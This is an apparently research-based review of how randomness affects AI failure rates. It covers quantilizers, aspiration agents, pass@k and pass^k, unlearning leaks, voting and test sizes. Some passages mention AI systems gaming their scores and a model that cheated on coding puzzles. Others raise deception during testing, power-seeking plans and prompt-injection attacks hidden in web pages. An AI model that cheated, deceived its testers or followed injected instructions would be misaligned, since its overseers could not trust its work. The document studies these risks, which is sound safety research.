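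Carey tested quantilizers on three harder tasks. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of a set of human demonstrations. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded being far to the right, although the real aim was to reach the finish quickly. In Hopper, a simulated robot scored points for leaning forward, although its real task was to move forward without falling. Video Pinball used the ordinary game score, which players could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a tactic Carey treated as undesirable.

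On all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the score exploited it and did badly at the real task, while the quantilizers did better. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and in Video Pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

The Hopper result is also weak evidence for random choice itself. When the trained robot ran, it used the average of the predicted movements at each joint instead of drawing one at random. Carey attributes the robot's success to the better demonstrations it imitated.

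### Aiming for a target

Another way to avoid extreme actions is to ask an agent for a particular result instead of as much as possible. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that do this. The user specifies an acceptable range for the expected result, called an aspiration. The paper's example is buying ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. An aspiration can also limit the probability of an undesired event.

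The agent needs a model of its environment, including the probability of each outcome. When the goal is a target for a single quantity, it works as follows:

1. For each action, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve after taking that action.
2. It picks a candidate action by any method.
3. If the target is within the candidate's range, it takes that action. Otherwise it also picks an action whose range lies on the other side of the target, and chooses between the two at random so that the average is right.
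4. When it sees the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position within the range that is now possible, and repeats the process.

Suppose a gardening robot should use 6 litres of water on average. Its candidate action can average anywhere from 0 to 4 litres, and another action can average 8 to 10. The robot flips a fair coin to choose between aiming for 4 litres with the first action and 8 with the second, which averages 6.

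If the candidate had a range of 4 to 8 litres, the robot would take the candidate without flipping a coin. The target of 6 is the midpoint of that range. Suppose the weather then changes the range to either 2 to 6 litres or 6 to 10, with equal probability. The robot's new target is the midpoint of the new range, either 4 or 8 litres, so the average target is still 6.

Dima and colleagues prove that this process meets any achievable target in expectation if the model is correct. Individual results can still be extreme. A greenhouse that is at 0°C half the time and 40°C the other half averages 20°C, but the plants would die. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the variation in the total low.

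Many actions can meet the same target, so the agent can choose among them for other reasons, such as safety. Dima and colleagues argue that choosing at random is a useful safety measure because "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". They base this claim on an analogy with quantilizers and offer no proof or experiment. But a quantilizer's guarantee comes from its base distribution, and choosing at random from all adequate actions provides no such guarantee. If 30 of 100 adequate actions are harmful, an agent that chooses uniformly among them will pick a harmful one 30% of the time.

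They also propose penalties to make safer actions more likely. One penalises actions that would enable the agent to make its environment very unpredictable, and another penalises departures from a default policy, such as one learned from people. The agent adds up each action's penalties and draws an action with probability proportional to e^(−β × total penalty). This is sampling with a temperature of 1/β, with penalties in place of logits. Dima and colleagues advise against always taking the action with the lowest penalty, because that would be another form of optimisation, with the same risk of unintended consequences.

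*Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, a report on an internship supervised by Jobst Heitzig, one of the four designers, describes early attempts to learn such behaviour by trial and error. The results were promising when the agent repeatedly chose among options with noisy rewards, but poor in more complex environments. In one training run, the agent underestimated how much reward it could get, so it began each episode with the maximising actions. It later learned to avoid reward towards the end of the episode to bring the total back down. An agent like this could meet its target on average while taking the extreme actions that the design is meant to prevent.

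### When the base distribution contains the harm

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on how good its base distribution is, as MIRI acknowledges. If the base distribution fails 0.1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may fail up to 10% of the time. At q = 0.001, the limit is 100%, so there is no guarantee.

Existing chatbots would often be poor base distributions for a quantilizer. In Broadwater's first study, about 7.6% of Gemma-3N-E4B-it's answers failed at temperature 1. A quantilizer based on this model, with the same prompts and q = 0.1, could fail on up to 76% of answers. *Embedded Agency* asks where developers would get a base distribution they could trust, and how they would estimate its expected cost.

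A designer can respond by choosing a larger q, which keeps the system closer to the base distribution. At q = 1, it fails exactly as often as the base does. But this gives up most of the gain in performance.

Hidden benefits cause a different problem, because the proof assumes that hidden costs are never negative. Suppose the base distribution comes from a person who takes an action with a hidden benefit of 1,000 in 1% of cases and an action with a hidden cost of 1,000 in another 1%. These cancel out, so the person's average hidden cost is zero. If the costly action scores in the top 10% and the beneficial one does not, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes the costly action 10% of the time and never takes the beneficial one, so its average hidden cost is 100.

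Carey extends the guarantee to hidden benefits up to a known limit. If hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, either imitation or plain maximisation gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

### When the highest-scoring action is safe

If the score is sound, randomising can add failures. In the one-in-a-million example, suppose the harmful action is in the top 1% but a safe action ranks first. A maximiser never takes the harmful action, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it on average once in 10,000 choices.

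Across many tasks, the maximiser's failure rate is the share of tasks on which a harmful action ranks first. If the harmful actions have a total base probability of one in a million on every task, the quantilizer fails on at most 1 in 10,000 tasks. The quantilizer therefore fails less often than the maximiser if the maximiser's failure rate is above 1 in 10,000, and may fail more often if it is below. A designer could choose between them by measuring the maximiser's rate accurately, but such rare failures are hard to count.

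Harm may also be common among high-scoring actions. If most effective plans for a goal involve acquiring money, computers or control over people, a random choice among effective plans will probably involve one of these. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution among the decision rules it analyses. MIRI's reply to this kind of worry relies on a different base distribution. If seizing resources is rare under that distribution, a quantilizer is less likely to do it, but this protection comes as much from the base distribution as from the random draw.

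### When the system makes many decisions

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, because applying a quantilizer separately to each decision can make a harmful sequence of actions far more likely.

Suppose an agent makes ten decisions, and harm occurs only if it takes one particular action every time. A person would take that action 1% of the time at each decision, independently, and so would cause the harm with probability 1 in 10^20. If the action always scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it every time, so the harm is certain. The guarantee has weakened from a factor of 1/q for a single decision to (1/q)^10 for the sequence.

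The designer could instead apply the quantilizer once, to whole ten-step plans. With q = 0.01, the harmful sequence then has a probability of at most 1 in 10^18, but the agent loses much of its advantage. If the scores of the separate decisions follow identical bell curves and add up, quantilizing the whole plan improves the total by an average of only 8.4 standard deviations of a single decision's score, compared with 26.7 for quantilizing each decision.

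This trade-off is unnecessary if each decision's cost is independent of the others and the costs add up. The expected total cost of quantilizing every decision is then at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. However, designers would have to be confident that no combination of individually harmless actions is dangerous.

### How much a quantilizer still optimises

Critics argue that a quantilizer is little different from an optimiser that can send only a short message. If a fixed list of actions is drawn at random from the base distribution, about one entry in 100 belongs to the top 1%. An optimiser that can name any of the first few hundred entries will therefore almost always find an action as good as a typical choice by a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Naming one of 100 entries takes log2(100), or about 6.6 bits. In general, the optimiser needs about log2(1/q) bits, plus a small constant.

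If the base distribution gives every action describable in n bits a probability of at least 2^(−n), a quantilizer with q = 2^(−n) scores at least as well as the best of those actions. Such actions can be dangerous even when n is small, since a short message could be a command to run a powerful program. Someone who would not trust a powerful optimiser limited to actions describable in n bits therefore has reason to distrust the quantilizer too.

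But the two systems can get similar scores and still differ in how likely they are to cause a particular harm. Singling out an action with a base probability of one in a million takes about 19.9 bits of selection, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has only 6.6. The 13.3-bit shortfall means that the quantilizer takes that action with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, which matches the limit from the proof. The critics' argument is most serious if the base distribution makes short, dangerous commands fairly probable.

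One such command would be to build or start a maximiser. A system that seeks only a good enough result might do this, since a maximiser is an effective way to get one. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if its base distribution gives that action a very low probability. *Embedded Agency* raises the further concern that a quantilizer has no particular reason to preserve its method of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents, and its guarantee would not cover the resulting systems' choices.

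## How failure probabilities add up over repeated calls

People call a deployed system thousands or millions of times, so the failure probability of a single draw does not measure how much harm the system does in use. Over many calls, randomness can make a rare failure almost certain to happen at least once. It can also make a failed task succeed if a user retries it enough times.

### How many failures, and whether there are any

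If each of n calls fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is n × p. This is true even if the failures tend to occur together. The chance of at least one failure also depends on whether the draws are independent, which they would not be if, say, several copies of a system shared a seed. With independent draws, the formula is the one already used for memorised passages:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

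When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), so the chance depends almost entirely on the expected number of failures. For p = 0.001:

| Calls | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The expected number of failures and the chance of at least one failure are nearly equal when the expected number is well below 1, because a second failure is then very unlikely. With more calls, the expected number keeps growing while the chance of at least one failure approaches 100%.

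The expected number of failures is the better measure for harms that add up, such as rude replies from a chatbot, while the chance of at least one failure is better for harms such as a leaked password, where the first leak does most of the damage. Suppose a lower temperature halves p from 0.001 to 0.0005. The expected number of failures then halves for any number of calls. The chance of at least one failure roughly halves over 100 calls, from 9.5% to 4.9%, but over 10,000 calls it only falls from 99.995% to 99.3%.

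### When one success is enough, and when one failure is too many

Researchers use two measures of success over repeated attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, describes pass@k as the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. It introduces pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Both are averages over tasks:

pass@k = average of 1 − p(x)^k

pass^k = average of (1 − p(x))^k

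If an agent fails a task 30% of the time, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts but only a 16.8% chance of succeeding in all five. The first number matters to a programmer who can run automated tests on five drafts and keep one that passes. The second matters to a company whose agent handles the same request from five customers, since each failure affects a customer.

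Retries help only if somebody can recognise a success. A user who draws five answers and picks one at random still fails 30% of the time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and checked the final state of the company's records. Many failed attempts had ended normally after making valid changes to the records, so the agent's replies and actions were a poor guide to whether it had done the job. In a real company, a retry would also start from records that the first attempt had changed.

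For a deterministic system, p(x) is always 0 or 1, so pass@k and pass^k both equal the success rate of a single attempt, but randomness makes them differ. Of the two systems described earlier with a failure rate of 40%, one always fails on 40% of its inputs, and the other has p(x) = 0.2 on half of its inputs and 0.6 on the other half. The deterministic system has a pass@5 and a pass^5 of 60%, while the random system has a pass@5 of 96% and a pass^5 of 17%. The five-attempt results that Bjarnason and colleagues reported for DeepSWE-preview show a similar gap.

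To estimate these measures, testers run each task more than k times and consider every possible group of k runs. If seven of ten runs succeed, 35 of the 120 groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 29%. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.7 would give 34%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that if every run fails, the estimate and its calculated margin of error are both zero, although the true chance of success may be above zero.

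### Why the average failure rate is not enough

Three systems can have the same average failure rate of 1% and still carry very different risks for someone who calls them repeatedly with the same prompt. The table shows what to expect from 100 calls on one randomly chosen prompt:

| How the failures are spread | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has p(x) = 1% | 1 | 63% |
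| One prompt in ten has p(x) = 10%, the rest 0 | 1 | 10% |
| One prompt in a hundred always fails, the rest never do | 1 | 1% |

In the last case, the unlucky user gets 100 failures and the other 99 users get none.

The difference disappears if each of the 100 calls uses a new randomly chosen prompt. Each call then has an independent 1% chance of failing, so all three systems have a 63% chance of at least one failure. The formula works with the average failure rate when a company's customers all ask different questions, but not when a tester sends one prompt 100 times.

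*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when repeated attempts share a hidden condition that affects their chance of success, such as task difficulty, pass^k is at least the average success rate raised to the power k. A large gap between the two is a reason not to treat the attempts as if they all had the same chance of success.

Li and colleagues ran a set of business tasks 20 times each, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them in all 20 attempts. It actually solved 47.5% of them every time and succeeded in about 36% of attempts at the rest.

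Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of attempts, about 15 percentage points below Claude Opus 5. But it solved only 10.9% of tasks on every attempt, about 37 points below Claude. It never solved 10.7% of tasks, and it solved the other 78% on some attempts but not others. Retries could therefore help Qwen much more often than its single-attempt score suggests, but it would be much less reliable for a company that needs the same task done correctly every time. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customers, whose replies could differ between attempts, rather than from the models' own sampling.

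### How hard inputs produce a power law

Uneven probabilities also explain why the benefit of extra attempts shrinks. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia models' repeated attempts at 128 maths problems. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each attempt, the chance that it is still unsolved after k attempts is (1 − s)^k. Each extra attempt multiplies this chance by the same factor, so it falls exponentially. The researchers confirmed this pattern for individual problems.

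Averaged over all the problems, though, the failure rate fell much more slowly than exponentially. It roughly followed a power law, in which each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the rate by the same factor. Strictly, the power law describes the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate once most problems are solved.

The explanation lies in how many problems have a very small s. If s were 0.5 for every problem, about 0.2% would remain unsolved after nine attempts and practically none after 99. If s is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − s)^k is 1/(k + 1), so 10% of problems remain unsolved after nine attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. After k attempts, the model has solved nearly all the problems with s well above 1/k, so most of those left have an s of around 1/k or less. With an even spread, the share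 of such problems shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of problems near s = 0 is about C × s^(b−1), for positive constants C and b, then for large k

share still unsolved ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a number that depends only on b. A smaller b means that more of the problems are nearly impossible and that the curve falls more slowly. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the number of attempts implies this pattern near zero.

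The same mathematics applies to failures, with p(x) in place of s. The curve then shows the share of inputs that have not yet failed. Inputs with p(x) just above zero keep producing first failures long after a test with few draws would have passed them as safe. If truncation made p(x) exactly zero on some inputs, the curve would level off at the share of those inputs.

The curve can also fall faster than a power law if no inputs have a very small p(x). Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on a set of harmful prompts, where every prompt produced a failure within the permitted attempts.

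They do not establish why the probabilities take this form. They suggest it may be because benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varying difficulty and because researchers are more likely to report a striking pattern. The difficulty of ordinary user requests may be distributed differently, so extrapolating from a benchmark to deployment may give inaccurate results.

### Unlearned text that comes back

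Drawing more answers also raises the chance that a model reveals something it was meant to forget. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) score each answer from 0 to 1 by how much it reveals, and define leak@k as the expected highest score among k answers. When the score can only be 0 or 1, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the k answers leaks.

In one test, they used several methods to make Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct forget facts about invented authors. They drew 200 answers per question at temperature 1 without truncation, and a second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The results included:

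| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with NPO and an entropy penalty | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Trained without the facts | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

NPO is a common unlearning method that trains a model away from the answers it should forget. If every answer had the same 20.6% chance of leaking, whatever the question, at least one of eight answers to a question would leak 84% of the time. The measured figure is 47.6%, because some questions often produce leaks and others hardly ever do.

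The model trained without the facts also appeared to leak on 62.2% of questions within 128 answers. It must have guessed correctly, or the judge must have accepted wrong answers. Much of the rise for the unlearned models may have the same cause, so leak@k overstates how much they remember. The gap between NPO and the model trained without the facts is a better sign of remaining memory, and it grows from 3.7 percentage points with one answer to 12.3 with 128.

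Scholten and colleagues' entropy penalty did not reduce leaks here. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' new method, did much better. It repeatedly samples answers during training, finds those that leak and adds them to the material the model is trained to forget.

Truncation also made a large difference. With top-p sampling at p = 0.2, leaks hardly increased with the number of answers, even at temperature 1. At that setting, whenever the most probable token has a probability of at least 20%, it is the only one left to sample, so the system behaves almost as it does under greedy decoding. With no truncation, leaks increased even at a temperature of 0.2.

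### Majority voting

A user who cannot recognise a correct answer can draw several answers and take the most common one. Suppose there are only two outcomes, failure and success, and the draws are independent. The vote fails if more than half of the draws are failures:

| Number of votes | Single draw fails 30% of the time | Single draw fails 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
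| 11 | 8% | 75% |
| 101 | less than 0.01% | 98% |
| Always taking the more probable outcome | 0 | 100% |

As the number of votes grows, the probability that the vote selects the more likely outcome approaches 1. Voting therefore makes failures rarer on inputs where a single call usually succeeds and more common on inputs where it usually fails.

The two sets of 1,000 prompts used earlier show both effects. In the set with 980 prompts at p(x) = 0.01 and 20 at 0.8, eleven votes lower the failure rate from 2.58% to 1.98%. In the set with 900 prompts at 0.001 and 100 at 0.6, they raise it from 6.09% to 7.5%.

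A vote can also give a different result from always choosing the most probable text, because it can count different wordings of the same answer together. In the seven-answer example, the refusal is the most probable single answer, but the harmful wordings have a combined probability of 60%. If the system sorts answers into harmful ones and refusals before counting, the majority of eleven votes is harmful 75% of the time.

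#### When wrong answers agree

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If it has a probability of 30% and 14 wrong answers have 5% each, a vote over many draws will almost always pick it, although a single draw fails 70% of the time. If one wrong answer has a probability of 40% instead, the vote will almost always pick that one.

Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more likely to agree. Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Althoubi drew eight answers per problem in each mode and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched. This chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons across five sets of problems. For the smaller model on one set of maths problems, it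 rose from 38% to 51%.

However, voting was no less useful overall. Reasoning also made the models right more often, which left fewer problems where a vote could go wrong. On the maths set, models with and without reasoning both gained about a quarter of the accuracy still available to them by voting over eight answers instead of giving one. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers the model seemed more confident in. This was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and problem set.

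Voting can also make a model worse on most questions in a difficult set. Althoubi cites a study by Bahuguna in which voting lowered accuracy on 57% of graduate-level science questions for one model and 66% for another. If a model rarely answers a question correctly, voting discards most of its occasional correct answers.

### Which failures another draw can remove

Retries and votes work only on failures that come and go between draws. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error is of this kind. For each question, they write

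error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average output and the correct one, and variance measures how far individual outputs differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

In their programming tests, the error is based on which automated checks the model's code passes. For a check that fails with probability p, the error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p × (1 − p). Over many checks, this gives

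error-incoherence = 1 − (average of p²) / (average of p)

The fraction on the right is also the chance that a randomly chosen failure recurs on a second independent draw. In this version, error-incoherence is therefore the chance that one retry removes a failure. For the three systems with an average failure rate of 1%, error-incoherence is 0.99 if every prompt has the same p(x), 0.9 if one prompt in ten has a p(x) of 10%, and 0 if one prompt in a hundred always fails.

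#### Reasoning length and model size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question. The tests included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In all of these tests, errors were less consistent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

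Harder questions usually need more reasoning, which could explain this result. To check, the researchers compared different answers to the same question. Answers with longer-than-usual reasoning had higher error-incoherence than answers with shorter reasoning, although both groups were about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the minimum of a mathematical function. Both bias and variance fell as these models became larger, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

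Hägele and colleagues also averaged the answer probabilities from several o4-mini responses. With E responses, the variance (the inconsistent part of the error) fell in proportion to 1/E, while the bias (the consistent part) stayed the same. They note in their summary that averaging may be impractical for agents whose actions cannot be undone.

They argue from these results that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for wrong goals that training rewards, which they believe were not an important factor in their tests. The model that Khalifa and colleagues trained on coding puzzles is an example of that exception. It cheated in 85% of its sampled answers, so sampling again would usually produce another cheating answer.

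Whether a mistake recurs also depends on its type. *CausalDS* (2026) ran AI agents three times on each of a set of data-analysis tasks. When an agent made a data-science mistake on a task at least once, it did so in all three runs 51.9% of the time. The figure was 35.6% for reasoning mistakes and 8.3% for problems with tools or the software environment. Retrying therefore works much better for a crashed tool than for a poor choice of statistical method. On each task of one type in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded on either all three attempts or none, so retrying those tasks would have gained nothing.

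#### Criticism of the measure

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) object to the version of error-incoherence used for multiple-choice questions. When the model's most common answer is correct, the measure counts all of its error as variance. A model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine therefore gets the maximum score of 1. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, and the right one otherwise, scores 0.125. As models improve, their most common answer is correct more often, so the score can rise even if their answers vary less.

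Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures of inconsistency to the same data, including how often two answers to the same question differ. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, the largest model in each of three families scored lower than the smallest on all four measures. This is strong evidence against the idea that larger models are generally less consistent. The original measure can still be useful for deciding when to resample. Taking a vote over many answers would correct nearly all the errors of the model that is right eight times out of nine, but would make the other model wrong almost every time.

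In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM points out that error-incoherence is a ratio, so a model can score high on it even when both its bias and its variance are tiny. He also argues that the experiments provide little evidence about whether a far more capable AI would pursue harmful goals, and that a deceptive one could look friendly and inconsistent during testing.

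Sohl-Dickstein, one of the original researchers, replied that parts of their summary had indeed been sloppy and that they had revised it. He maintained that the link between longer tasks and inconsistent errors was extremely robust. He also argued that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome people did not want. This bias would be visible only if the tests included situations in which the AI acted on its goal.

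The result for reasoning length has another possible explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that on many questions, a long argument can make more of the answers seem plausible than a short one can. Longer reasoning would then come with more varied answers for any model, because of the questions themselves. Comparing long and short answers to the same question does not rule this out.

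Some variation in answers is also harmless, for example when a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. Graham and colleagues tried to exclude these cases by writing 175 clear questions, either with high stakes or with an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times and used another model to sort the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question, so asking again would seldom change a harmful position. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. Asking it again would more often replace a harmful answer with a safe one, but a safe first answer would also be weaker evidence that the next would be safe.

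## How to estimate a failure rate and compare two designs

An evaluator can't observe p(x) directly. They send a limited number of prompts to a system, draw one or more answers to each and count the failures, so the measured rate differs from the true one by chance. Failure rates under sampling and greedy decoding often differ by only a percentage point or two, and a small test can miss the difference or get its direction wrong.

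### Prompts and samples

Suppose an evaluator picks m prompts at random from those the system will receive and draws k answers to each. The estimated failure rate is the share of failures among all m × k answers. Write V for the variance of p(x) from one prompt to another, and W for the average of p(x) × (1 − p(x)). Then

variance of the estimate = (V + W/k) / m

The square root of this variance is the standard error. In a large test, the estimate is within about two standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time.

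Extra answers per prompt reduce only the part of the variance that comes from W, while extra prompts reduce both parts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which p(x) is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Drawing two answers per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third. Drawing four cuts it by half, as does doubling the number of prompts and drawing one answer for each. No number of answers per prompt can cut it by more than two thirds.

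The three systems from the previous section, each with an average failure rate of 1%, show how much the choice can matter. Here are the standard errors, in percentage points, for three ways of spending 1,000 calls:

| Test | Every prompt has p(x) = 1% | One prompt in ten has p(x) = 10% | One prompt in a hundred always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
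| 100 prompts, 10 answers each | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| 1 prompt, 1,000 answers | 0.31 | 3.0 | 9.9 |

If new prompts are free, getting one answer to each is never worse than getting several answers to fewer prompts. Answers to the same prompt share its p(x), so they provide little information about other prompts. In the bottom right case, the test would find no failures 99% of the time. An evaluator who treated the answers as 1,000 independent trials would conclude that the failure rate was below about 0.3%, even though it is 1%.

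Miller recommends averaging the scores for each prompt first, then calculating the standard error from the spread of those averages. Prompts can also be related to each other. One collection of 2,500 maths questions consists of 250 questions in ten languages, and its correct standard error was 1.9 times the one calculated as if all the questions were independent. For a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated that way.

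Drawing extra answers per prompt is worthwhile when prompts are scarce or expensive. If a new prompt costs c times as much as an answer, the best number of answers per prompt, k, is about the square root of c × W/V. In Miller's example W/V is 2, so if a prompt costs 50 times as much as an answer, the best k is about ten.

The ten runs of DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym at temperature 1 show that repeating runs reduces the error only so far. Bjarnason and colleagues report that its success rate on the 500 software tasks had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which implies that W is about 0.11. The average success rate of 34.4% gives a total variance of 0.226, so V is also about 0.11. When the success rate is used as an estimate for software tasks in general, its standard error is therefore 2.1 points with one run, 1.6 with ten and 1.5 with an unlimited number. Reducing the standard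 error to 1 point would take about 1,240 tasks with ten runs each.

The number of answers to draw also depends on the purpose of the test. Larsen recommends one response under greedy decoding and more at higher temperatures, but that advice is for finding each prompt's majority label, not for estimating an average over prompts.

Sometimes an evaluator can avoid sampling answers. If one token decides whether the output is a failure, as in a multiple-choice test without written reasoning, Miller recommends using the token's probability as the score. This gives p(x) exactly and reduces W to zero. Hayes and colleagues similarly calculated the probability that a model would output a memorised passage by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

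### Intervals for small counts

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. The simplest version extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. It works well when there are many failures and badly when there are few. For 3 failures in 300 independent trials, it runs from −0.1% to 2.1%, and for no failures its width is zero.

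The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true rate for which the observed count would not be surprising. With n trials, an observed rate r and z = 1.96, its two ends are

(r + z²/(2n) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 failures in 300 trials, the Wilson interval is 0.34% to 2.9%. It extends further above the observed 1% than below it because the true rate has more room to be higher than lower. Larsen uses Wilson intervals for the share of prompts whose label changed across 20 settings. For Gemma 3 12B, the label changed on 18.4% of 876 prompts, with an interval of 16.0% to 21.1%.

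When a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the upper bound is about 1%.

For example, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports on tests of attacks that hide instructions in a web page to take over an AI agent. None succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.3%, if the scenarios are independent and typical of the attacks the agent will face.

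Both methods need independent trials. If 300 answers come from 30 prompts, and some prompts always fail while the others never do, the test contains only 30 independent trials and the upper bound is about 10%. Separate answers from a deployed service may also be related. Broadwater treats each answer as an independent trial but warns that shared conditions on the provider's servers could make the resulting intervals too narrow.

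### How large a test to run

To tell two failure rates a and b apart, an evaluator who gives each design its own prompts, with one answer to each, needs about this many trials per design:

n = 7.85 × (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / (a − b)²

This is a special case of Miller's formula. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295/0.0001, or about 2,300 trials per design.

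| Failure rates | Trials per design | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 20 and 39 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |

Detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes roughly the same number of failures whatever the starting rate, so it takes more trials when failures are rarer. Below about one failure in a thousand trials, evaluators usually need methods other than plain counting. Smaller relative differences also take more trials to detect. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 1.1% rate takes about 163,000 trials per design.

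### Comparing a sampled design with a greedy one

Giving both designs the same prompts can greatly reduce these numbers. The evaluator subtracts one design's average result from the other's on each prompt, then averages the differences. If a prompt is hard for both designs, most of its difficulty cancels. The variance of the average difference is

(variance of the difference in p(x) + W_S/k_S + W_G/k_G) / m

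where S stands for the sampled design and G for the greedy one. In principle W_G is zero, because p(x) under greedy decoding can only be 0 or 1.

Consider a large pool of prompts in the same proportions as an earlier example, where p(x) is 0.01 on 98% of prompts and 0.8 on the other 2%. Sampling fails 2.58% of the time and greedy decoding 2.0%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference of 0.58 points, an evaluator would need approximately:

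| Test | Prompts | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each design, one answer each | 20,900 | 20,900 |
| Same prompts, one answer from each design | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Same prompts, ten sampled answers and one greedy answer | 500 | 5,500 |

Repeated sampling helps here because pairing removes most of the variation between prompts and each new prompt also needs a greedy call. The last figure is a bare minimum, since 500 prompts would include only about ten of the hard ones.

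Wang found similar improvements in real tests after comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models. On the programming test HumanEval, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points before an unpaired test with one answer per problem can confirm the difference. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Song and colleagues found a 5.5-point gap between sampling and greedy decoding for GPT-4-Turbo on HumanEval, which is too small for an unpaired test with one answer per problem to confirm. But they used the same problems for both and sampled 128 answers per problem, so a paired analysis might well confirm it.

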